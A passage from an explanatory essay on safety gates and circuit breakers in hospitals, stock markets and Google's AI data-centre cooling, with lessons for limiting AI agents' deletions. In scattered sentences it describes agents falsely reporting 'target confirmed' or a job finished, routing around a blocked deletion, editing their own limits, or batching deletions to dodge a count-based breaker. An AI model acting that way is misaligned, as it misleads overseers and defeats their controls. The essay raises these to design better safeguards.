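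Showing fewer and better warnings does help. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* describes a randomized trial in nine intensive care units, where patients received 12 percent fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software warned only about those combinations. That reduction was far smaller than the change in drug orders that Strom's stop produced.

### Warnings and stops in the same pump

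Infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein at a set rate, contain both kinds of check. A soft limit produces a warning that the nurse can override, but a hard limit forces the nurse to reprogram the pump or stop using its safety software. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Its authors work for Baxter, which sells infusion pumps.

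Staff overrode 92.9 percent of soft-limit alerts and 97.8 percent of warnings about a large change in rate. Hard limits produced less than a tenth of all alerts but 68 percent of the events the study counted as corrections. The 68 percent figure is high partly by definition, because staff cannot keep the original setting when it exceeds a hard limit. The data do not show how many of the original settings would have hurt anyone.

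The pumps also have a "basic mode" with no drug limits, which staff used for 542,051 infusions, or about 4 percent. Staff who reach a hard limit that is wrong for the patient can switch to this mode, but this also turns off the correct limits.

### A pause imposed by procedure

Hospitals can also require a pause without software to enforce it. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, divided among three points at which the operating team goes through them aloud: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Before the incision, everyone stops, gives their name and role, confirms the patient, the site and the procedure, and discusses what might go wrong.

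*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) followed 3,733 patients before eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

Five years later, Urbach and colleagues found no such effect in Ontario. Their study was much larger, with 109,341 patients before the checklist and 106,360 after it, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths fell by 8.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Studies elsewhere found effects between these two. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* cites an Australian study in which deaths fell by 23.3 percent and an Italian one in which they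 fell by 27 percent at 90 days but did not differ at 30 days.

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. In the four high-income hospitals in the 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which was also not statistically significant. Another is that the Ontario hospitals did not really use the checklist. The province required them to report publicly how often they used it, and the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably ticked the boxes without holding the conversations the checklist called for. The eight hospitals in the 2009 study, by contrast, each had a local leader and training for staff.

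It is also possible that the original study overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and Haynes and colleagues acknowledged that people may work better when they know someone is observing them, although the results did not depend on whether an observer was in the room. Their figures for each hospital make it hard to credit the checklist's individual steps with the whole improvement. They tracked six steps, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting sponges:

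| Hospital | Patients who received all six steps, before → after | Patients with complications, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0% → 0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | 0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

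Hospital 1 was already doing nearly everything and improved anyway. Perhaps the team discussions helped, or something unrelated to the checklist did. Hospital 5 accounts for over a third of the overall fall in complications. It never completed all six steps for any patient, but it benefited from a specific change in care that the checklist prompted. The share of its patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8 to 96.2 percent, and its wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent.

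Instructing an agent to confirm the target before deleting anything can fail in the same way as a checklist, because the agent can output "target confirmed" without having looked the target up.

### What a way past the stop needs

Because clinicians cannot skip a hard stop, it changes far more decisions than a warning does, but it also does more damage when its rule does not fit the case. A clinician can dismiss a bad warning in a few seconds, while a bad stop may deprive a patient of three days of treatment. Strom thought hospitals should reserve hard stops for cases with no acceptable alternative, such as a prescription of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. In one study from a review of hard stops that TechTarget covered, the researchers thought clinicians had accepted the stops because they were rare.

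Most rules have exceptions, so most hard stops need a way to request one. The process in Philadelphia worked badly because everything after the refusal depended on the prescriber's memory. The software rejected the order and did nothing more, even though the patient might still need the drug. It could have kept the order open, sent it to the pharmacist and alerted someone else if nobody had decided within an hour. The same problem arises when a gate refuses an agent's deletion. If the gate only returns an error message, the agent may drop the step, report the job as finished, or try another command that does the same thing. Keeping the request pending until a named person answers it prevents the first two outcomes, and checking the deletion itself, whatever command is used, deals with the third.

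Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan used a stricter override process. To override an alert about a contraindicated drug pair, a physician had to phone the pharmacist for a password that changed daily, then enter it with a reason. Nasuhara and colleagues found that physicians cancelled 59 of 170 such orders and went ahead with 111. The patients' records showed no incidents from the combinations up to 28 months later. The researchers looked for harm from drug interactions but not for the delays that ended the Philadelphia trial.

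Requiring a password was more effective than requiring a reason. Nearly all physicians chose "others" from the menu of reasons, so the hospital learned almost nothing from their answers. Requiring a reason would be even less effective with an agent, which can write a plausible justification for any action in a second or two. An override preserves the benefit of the stop only if it requires something the agent cannot produce by itself, such as a person's approval or a fresh backup that the gate can verify.

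An override should also apply only to the action that was blocked. The password in the Japanese system released one order, whereas switching a pump to basic mode removes every drug limit. An agent gets similarly broad access when someone issues a temporary administrator key to get past one refusal and then forgets to revoke it.

Finally, someone has to read the record of overrides and change the rules accordingly. At Hokkaido, the most common alert was for statins combined with fibrates, two types of cholesterol drug. Physicians overrode it 35 times and cancelled the order 8 times. When physicians with a pharmacist on the phone still go ahead four times out of five, the rule is probably too broad. If it stays in place, they learn to treat asking for the password as a formality, as the Therac-25's operators had come to treat pressing P at the console.

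## Stock markets: circuit breakers for trading at machine speed

The Philadelphia hospitals' software checked one drug order at a time. Brokers and stock exchanges also need checks on totals, because a trading program can send thousands of orders that each look ordinary but together threaten the firm. This happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It lost more than $460 million on orders its software sent in 45 minutes.

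### Knight Capital and the eighth server

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated the loss. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a program called SMARS, which split a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges.

Knight was updating SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that started that morning. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused the same flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg, which would no longer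 stop when the order was filled.

In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the reused flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

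Knight had some warning. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Similarly, AECL had meant the Therac-25's malfunction codes for its own developers.

At the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the account limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Engineers tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

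Undoing the latest change spread the fault to more servers, though it is a sensible first response to a new fault. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If staff had disconnected SMARS first, the same wrong diagnosis could have cost the firm much less.

### What a position limit would have capped

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The combined position of $6.65 billion grew by an average of $148 million a minute.

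Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where this position accumulated, but no software stopped new orders when the account passed it. At its average rate of growth, the position reached that limit in less than a second. The final loss was about 7 percent of the position. At the same percentage, stopping at $2 million would have meant a loss of about $140,000. An enforced limit of $100 million for the whole firm would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million.

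These estimates are rough. Orders already on their way to an exchange could still have taken the position past the limit, so a limit has to count both outstanding orders and completed trades. But a smaller position would probably have lost a smaller percentage of its value, because Knight's own trading moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent.

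The limit also has to apply to purchases and sales added together. Knight's purchases exceeded its sales by only $350 million, about 5 percent of the combined position, so a limit on the difference would have triggered far too late.

The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. It probably could have, though the hospital simulation described earlier shows how easily people skip such checks. A position limit would have worked whatever the cause, as would comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed only that system afterward, the same approach AECL had taken to the Therac-25's bugs.

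In October 2013 the SEC announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule already required automatic limits when the accident happened. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule, but their review largely confirmed that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

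### The flash crash of May 2010

Two years before Knight's accident, a much broader failure exposed gaps in the exchanges' own checks. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The group set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume rises in a panic, so this rule made the program sell faster as conditions got worse.

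The E-mini fell 5.1 percent in about 13 minutes. Buy orders dwindled to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. Then, at 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose 6.4 percent.

A five-second pause stops traders from racing to trade ahead of one another and gives others time to place buy orders. It is too short for most people to reconsider their decisions, and a program that sells regardless of price would have kept selling after a pause of any length. The timing of the recovery suggests that the pause caused it, but a single case cannot prove this. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, had worsened the crash without causing it. They recommended more short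 pauses, each followed by a coordinated reopening.

The pause covered only the futures contract. More than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges had a market-wide halt, but it required a 10 percent fall. The market fell 9 percent, so the halt never started, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). In 2012 the SEC approved lower thresholds for the market-wide halt and price bands for single stocks. It had proposed the broker rule before the crash and adopted it in November 2010.

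### Checks at the broker, the stock and the whole market

| Check | What it measures | Who can override it | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits at the broker | Price, size and repetition of orders, and total exposure | Only the broker providing access to the market | The broker releases the order or raises the limit, or the sender corrects the order |
| Price band on one stock | Distance from the average price over five minutes | No trader; the stock's main exchange declares the pause and may extend it | After five minutes, or longer if extended |
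| Market-wide halt | Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close | No trader or broker | After at least 15 minutes for falls of 7 or 13 percent; the next trading day for 20 percent |

Of the three, only the broker's limits stop a bad order before it reaches an exchange. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), puts these limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer whose program hits a limit cannot raise it. An agent's limits need the same protection, because an agent with permission to edit its own limit effectively has no limit.

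The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that a broker may check an order by hand only if no electronic system takes part in carrying it out. Otherwise, the check must be automated. Brokers that use separate control systems must also coordinate them, because a customer could stay under the limit in each system while far exceeding the overall limit. Fifty AI agents with separate allowances could exceed an overall limit in the same way.

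Brokers can make exceptions, but these create their own risks. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, distinguishes hard blocks, which reject an order, from soft blocks, which hold it until someone reviews it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that raised limits during the day without approval or failed to return temporary limits to their original values. Good firms document why they released a blocked order and have a supervisor separately review the reasons.

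Price bands prevent trades at absurd prices, whoever sends the orders. The LULD ("limit up/limit down") Plan sets them at 5 percent above and below the recent average price for most large stocks and 10 percent for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If a stock with a 5 percent band has a recent average of $25, it can't trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. If sellers' best offer falls to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy or cancel all the offers at that price, which lets a brief disturbance pass without stopping trading. If any offers remain, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause.

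The market-wide halts are a last resort. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), falls of 7 and 13 percent can each trigger only one halt a day, and neither can trigger one after 3:25 p.m. A 20 percent fall closes the market at any time. During a halt, traders can still cancel waiting orders, including any they have noticed are mistakes. Trading resumes through auctions, which collect buy and sell orders and find one price for them. If an auction on the NYSE Arca or NYSE American exchange cannot find a price within set bounds, the exchange's software widens the bounds and tries again after five minutes.

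The thresholds have needed repeated revision. The first rules, in 1988, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 or 400 points, then 12 and 19 percent. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that these falls were only 4.5 and 7 percent. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but both halts occurred on 27 October 1997 after falls that the industry considered too small to justify them. The SEC then approved percentage thresholds of 10, 20 and 30, which proved too high in 2010. A limit of "fifty deletions a day" would go out of date as a company's systems grew, just as the point thresholds did as share prices rose.

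### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand halts in a day

The price bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when share prices dropped sharply at the opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products were funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. About 80 percent of all exchange-traded products had no halts.

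Other safeguards partly caused the halts. The New York Stock Exchange's own protections delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares held by such funds. Traders then had trouble working out what the funds were worth, and the funds' prices fell rapidly. This does not explain everything, since a large fund tracking Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile even though those shares had opened on time.

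Critics also blamed the way trading resumed. One critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* thought a five-minute pause was sometimes too short for the underlying markets to settle, so some funds halted again soon after reopening. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, head of the brokerage Convergex, told the committee that market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, often stayed out of the reopening auctions. A pause can't restore an orderly price without the traders needed to set one.

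Software systems depend on one another in a similar way. Suppose a breaker stops an agent that updates an inventory list while another agent keeps placing orders based on that list. The halt may prevent one kind of damage and cause another, unless the breaker also stops the second agent or warns it that the list is out of date.

### Did the March 2020 halts calm the market?

The current market-wide circuit breakers first halted trading during the Covid-19 crash, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time after a 7 percent fall. On 16 March, trading stopped one second after the market opened. The mechanism worked well. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time each day, and all had reopened within 30 minutes of the halt's end. However, some options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, continued to trade, and exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades.

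It is less clear whether the halts calmed traders. The index fell further after each of the four, and on 16 March it reached a low of 12.18 percent below the previous close. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers pointed out that prices became less volatile after the halts. The SEC considered this inconclusive, because volatility normally falls after the first part of the day and three of the halts came too early to allow a comparison with earlier trading. It accepted that the halts did not appear to have harmed the market, and made the circuit breakers permanent in 2022.

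*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes over time between affected and unaffected cases. It reports that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after reopening, but so did trading volume, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, published by the exchanges' own trade body, reports lower trading costs and less pressure to sell once trading resumed. These results support the halts as a way to bring buyers back, but do not establish that the halts reduce volatility.

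### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt can also make one more likely, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who fears being unable to sell during a halt may sell early, which pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others a reason to sell too.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market mathematically, with and without a halt. In the model, volatility rises steeply as prices approach the threshold, which makes the halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supported this prediction. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy also noted that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as they neared a 7 percent decline.

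In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when its main share index moved 5 percent, and a closure for the rest of the day at 7 percent. Within four trading days both had happened twice, and the authorities suspended the system. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* reports that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices. The design probably made matters worse, because after the first halt a further move of only two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day. In the United States, the gap between the first halt and a full-day closure is 13 points.

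The American working group found no magnet effect in March 2020. It argued that prices kept falling past 7 percent after trading reopened and settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. This is weak evidence, because where prices settle after a halt does not show whether fear of the halt drove them down beforehand. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* provides better evidence that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, likewise found less trading and more stability near the threshold in most of the halts they studied.

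The four American halts all occurred within ten days during one crisis, so they cannot settle the question. The effect seems to depend on how close the thresholds are and how long investors expect to be unable to trade. It also requires someone to anticipate the halt. An agent whose instructions mention a limit of ten delete commands could anticipate a halt too, and might put a hundred deletions into one command. The breaker should therefore count deleted objects rather than commands.

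### The software pattern of the same name

Programmers borrowed the term "circuit breaker" for a piece of code that sits between a program and a service it calls. Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in the 2007 book *Release It!*. It has three states, named after an electrical circuit:

- Closed: requests pass through normally, and the breaker counts failures. If there are too many within a set period, it opens.
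- Open: the breaker rejects every request immediately, which gives the struggling service time to recover.
- Half-open: after a waiting period, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed it closes again, and if they fail it reopens.

The same name also refers to a training technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output.

The standard software pattern would not have saved Knight. It counts failed requests, but the exchanges accepted and carried out millions of Knight's orders, so each one succeeded. An agent that deletes the wrong servers also succeeds every time. A breaker for destructive actions has to count the actions themselves, or the objects they affect. (A rule that halts a coding agent after repeated denials counts refusals instead, so it too misses harmful actions that nothing refused.)

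The half-open state also needs to change. A successful trial request shows that a service has recovered, but a successful trial deletion shows only that the agent can still delete things. Before the breaker closes, a person should review what the agent has deleted and why. The half-open state can then allow a few deletions, each with that person's approval.

### Setting a threshold for deletions

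Suppose a company's agents together delete an average of four old test servers an hour, at random and independently of one another. The breaker allows a fixed number of deletions in each clock hour and opens on the next request. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, shows how often normal work would set it off:

**P(more than L deletions) = 1 − the sum, from k = 0 to L, of e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!**

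Here L is the number allowed, and the working week is 40 hours.

| Deletions allowed per hour | Hours with a false stop | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.1% | About half a week |
| 9 | 0.8% | About 3 weeks |
| 12 | 0.03% | About 90 weeks |

A limit of twelve is the best of the three. It allows at most five more wrong deletions in an hour than a limit of seven, and it nearly eliminates the false stops that would lead staff to reset the breaker without checking why it tripped. An agent wrongly deleting 20 servers a minute would reach the limit in 36 seconds, but if the company relied on someone noticing after ten minutes, it would lose 200 servers. The breaker reduces the minutes to detection in the formula for expected harmful actions.

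Real deletions are less regular than this. When a project ends, a team may have a legitimate reason to remove thirty servers at once, which the breaker would stop. Someone could approve a higher limit for that list of servers, with the limit returning to 12 automatically afterwards, as FINRA advises for brokers. The breaker should also measure a rolling hour, since an agent could otherwise use one allowance just before the clock resets and another just after. Using a rolling hour would cause somewhat more false stops than the table shows.

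No rate threshold catches every error. An agent that wrongly deletes two servers an hour, on top of the normal four, would trip this breaker in fewer than 1 percent of hours and could remove 80 servers in a week. A rate threshold also can't protect the production database if that is the first thing the agent deletes. Production servers therefore need an interlock or a separate limit of zero, and the other servers still need soft deletes so that someone can reverse the slow errors.

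### AI agents that trade

SEC staff said in 2014 that the broker rule covers every order, whether a trader enters it or a computer generates it. An order from an AI agent therefore has to stay within the same limits. The rule requires checks on an order's effects, as Bainbridge recommended, so the regulator did not have to anticipate language models.

The regulator FINRA nevertheless warned in its oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them. It suggested that firms consider where to require human oversight, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions.

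The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was more worried about the market as a whole. In April 2025 it warned that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. It also warned that firms relying on the same few models could take similar positions. Limits at each broker offer little protection against this, because every firm could stay within its limit while all of them sell at once. Price bands and market-wide halts would still take effect, but only after prices had moved.

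## Data-centre cooling: an AI controller behind fixed limits

A data centre cannot stop its cooling when the controller reaches a limit, as a trading program can stop trading, because the servers keep producing heat. So when Google let an AI system control the cooling of several data centres in 2018, it put fixed limits on the AI's choices and kept the older, rule-based controls ready to take over.

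The AI used neural networks trained on past readings to predict how the cooling equipment would respond to different settings. Although it was not a language model, its designers still had to decide what would replace the checks that operators had made by hand.

### From advice to control

A cooling plant contains pumps, cooling towers and chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. Each works towards a setpoint, a target such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. The best combination of setpoints changes with the weather and the load, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

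DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built a system that only gave advice. Evans and Gao (2016) reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent in tests at a live data centre. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves. They learned some useful practices, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that following the advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual step.

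*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a Google system that controlled the cooling equipment directly while operators supervised. The equipment initially used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than it had before AI control, and about 30 percent less after nine months.

The 40 percent saving under advice and the 30 percent saving under direct control are not directly comparable, because the first came from tests at one site and the second was an average over several. Google had also confined the AI to a narrow range of operating conditions, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range later.

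### One control cycle

The 2018 system repeated this cycle every five minutes:

1. Snapshot. The AI, which ran in the cloud, received readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling system.
2. Prediction. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. Choice. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence and looked for the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
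4. First check. The chosen action had to satisfy a list of safety limits that the operators had defined.
5. Second check. The AI sent the action to the data centre, where the local control system compared it with its own limits before carrying it out.
6. Fallback. If the AI broke a safety limit anyway, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time, and the site's conventional rules would then run the plant.

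The two checks are gates, and the automatic switch is a kind of circuit breaker because it responds to what has happened in the plant. Operators set the limits, watched the results and could take back control, but they no longer approved each action. This is close to the higher-level supervision that Bainbridge thought people could manage when a computer makes the detailed decisions.

Gamble and Gao wrote that the system was operating safely and dependably. They gave no figures for how often the checks rejected an action or how often the conventional rules took over, so there is little evidence in their account that each part of the design was needed.

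### Results since 2018

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of the method. It describes a later project with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building control systems, that adapted the method for a university campus and for a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's conventional rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared the two controllers over hours with similar weather and load.

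The AI used 9 percent less energy than the conventional rules at the university and 13 percent less at the other site. It kept temperatures and other readings within limits about as often as they did. This was a fairer test than Google's comparison with past performance because the two controllers alternated. Trane had also tuned its rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from another learned controller in a working data centre. It also mentions criticism that Google's 40 percent figure was not reproducible. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

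Many operators remain unwilling to hand over control to AI. In a 2025 survey of 630 operators, 73 percent said they would trust a properly trained AI to analyse sensor data or alarms, but only 35 percent would let it control equipment (Smolaks, 2025, *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*). *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) again found that operators trusted AI most for lower-risk uses.

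### What a limit can guarantee

The system that Luo and colleagues built had 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. An action limit might forbid setting the first chiller above 42°F, which code can enforce with certainty by discarding any command that breaks it. A limit on a reading might require the supply water to stay below 45°F. The water temperature also depends on the weather, the people in the building and earlier actions, so the AI could only predict whether an action would break that limit.

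It made the prediction with ten neural networks, trained from different random starting points. Their average prediction is μ, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. For an upper limit, the rule was:

**keep an action only if μ + σ ≤ limit**

Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F. If σ is 0.3, the prediction plus σ is 44.8°F and the AI keeps the action in consideration. If σ is 0.8, the total is 45.3°F and the AI discards it. The safety margin is widest where the networks' predictions differ most. In 5 percent of its decisions, the AI tried actions with uncertain outcomes to learn from the results, but it chose only among actions that had passed both kinds of limit.

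All ten networks could still make the same mistake. In early versions, the predictions barely depended on the actions. The conventional rules had nearly always made the same choices, so the networks predicted past readings accurately without learning what a different choice would do. The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected.

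If a network's predictions do not take actions into account, they cannot be used to identify efficient actions or dangerous ones, so a single fault would disable both the AI's judgement and its own safety filter. The limits on actions and the local control system's checks would still have worked, because they did not depend on the networks' predictions.

The same fault limits what a trial run can establish. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulation benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes testing a controller in simulation and then with real hardware before running it at a data centre in "shadow mode", in which it logs its decisions without carrying them out. Shadow mode lets operators safely spot decisions that look absurd, but it cannot show how the plant would have behaved if those decisions had been carried out.

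Some evidence suggests that correcting a controller's unsafe actions works better than training alone. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), one controller first learned by imitation, and separate code then corrected its unsafe actions. It exceeded temperature limits far less often than a controller that was merely penalised for overheating during training. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the correction and how much from the imitation.

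### Why a slow process suits this design

Google's controller acted once every five minutes, or 0.2 times a minute. That is a tenth of the rate assumed earlier for a person deleting servers by hand, so with the other assumptions unchanged, the expected number of harmful actions before a halt is also a tenth, or 0.002.

Most mistakes were also easy to reverse. In the 2022 system, a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, and the effect of the old setting disappeared just as quickly. The AI could change a setting by only a limited amount in one step, and it could replace a bad setting in the next cycle.

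Actions with longer-lasting effects caused problems. To protect the chillers, the plant could not turn one on or off more than once every two hours, so turning one off was safe only if the others could meet the cooling demand for that long. Luo and colleagues used fixed rules instead of the neural networks to make this decision. They did not let the AI control the order in which the chillers ran at all, because the consequences lasted for weeks. The networks still made the decisions whose results would appear within about 15 minutes, soon enough to correct them.

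Data centres may be losing some of this slack. Donnellan and colleagues found that 24 percent of operators had some server racks drawing 30 kilowatts or more, up from 19 percent a year earlier. If the cooling fails, a room producing twice the heat warms roughly twice as fast, other things being equal, so a check that runs every five minutes becomes less adequate.

### Keeping protection separate from control

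Engineers who design chemical plants have long kept protection separate from control. One system holds a reactor at its target temperature. A second system, usually with its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts the reactor down if the temperature passes a limit. IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, calls for enough separation that a failure of the control system does not compromise the protection. Engineers can then improve the controller, or replace it with an AI, without trusting it with the plant's safety. AECL gave up this separation when it left hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25.

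Google's design only partly followed the principle. The first check ran alongside the AI, and the second ran in the local system that also controlled the equipment. Gamble and Gao did not say whether the second check had its own sensors. If the same operators wrote both sets of limits, any limit they forgot would be missing from both. The servers have more independent protection, because modern processors slow down or shut off when their own sensors detect overheating.

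A miscalibrated sensor at one of the 2022 sites shows why safety checks need separate measurements. A chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The 45°F limit applied to the main sensor, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which made the main sensor read 45°F. This saved energy within the limit if the main sensor was right, but if that sensor was reading 2°F low, the water was too warm and every check that used it would still have approved the setting.

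### The arithmetic of two checks

If two checks each miss one dangerous action in ten and fail independently, both will miss one in 100 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a shared sensor. Of the 0.1 probability that a check fails, 0.01 is then shared and 0.09 is independent:

**P(both fail) ≈ 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181**

About 1.8 dangerous actions in 100 now get past both checks, nearly twice as many. The effect is much larger for better checks:

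| Each check misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if a tenth of failures are shared | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1.8 in 100 | 1.8 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 11 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 101 in 1,000,000 | 101 times |

In the bottom row, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so adding more checks with the same weakness does little to reduce it. A third check that misses one action in ten would reduce the combined miss rate to 0.1 percent if all three were independent, but only to about 1.07 percent if the shared cause could defeat all three. Giving one check a different sensor, or having a different team write its limits, could reduce the risk more than adding a third check.

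The tenth is only an assumption. The true share depends on the pair of checks, and Claude Code, discussed below, provides a measured example.

### What the design needs

This design works only if somebody knows which conditions are safe and can measure whether the plant is in them. That was hard even for cooling. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but struggled to list them all in advance, since nobody had asked them to before. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted one another and left the AI with no permitted action, so the conventional rules took over. Others were so strict that the conventional rules broke them too.

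Cooling is still a favourable case because the AI chose 12 settings, each with a known range, such as 40 to 52°F for a chiller. An agent with command-line access can produce an almost unlimited variety of commands, and no sensor measures whether somebody still needs a file. A gate can enforce limits only on the parts of the job that software can measure, such as the age of a server's last backup.

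The fallback is also harder to copy in a software agent. Smolaks describes how Vigilent's cooling product switches to full cooling when its AI has a problem, which wastes energy but protects the servers. For a software agent, the nearest equivalent is often to do nothing. That is safe before a deletion but may not be safe halfway through moving a database. Someone has to design a safe stopping point for such a job, and a person has to take over afterwards, a step that was missing from the Philadelphia drug trial.

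### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

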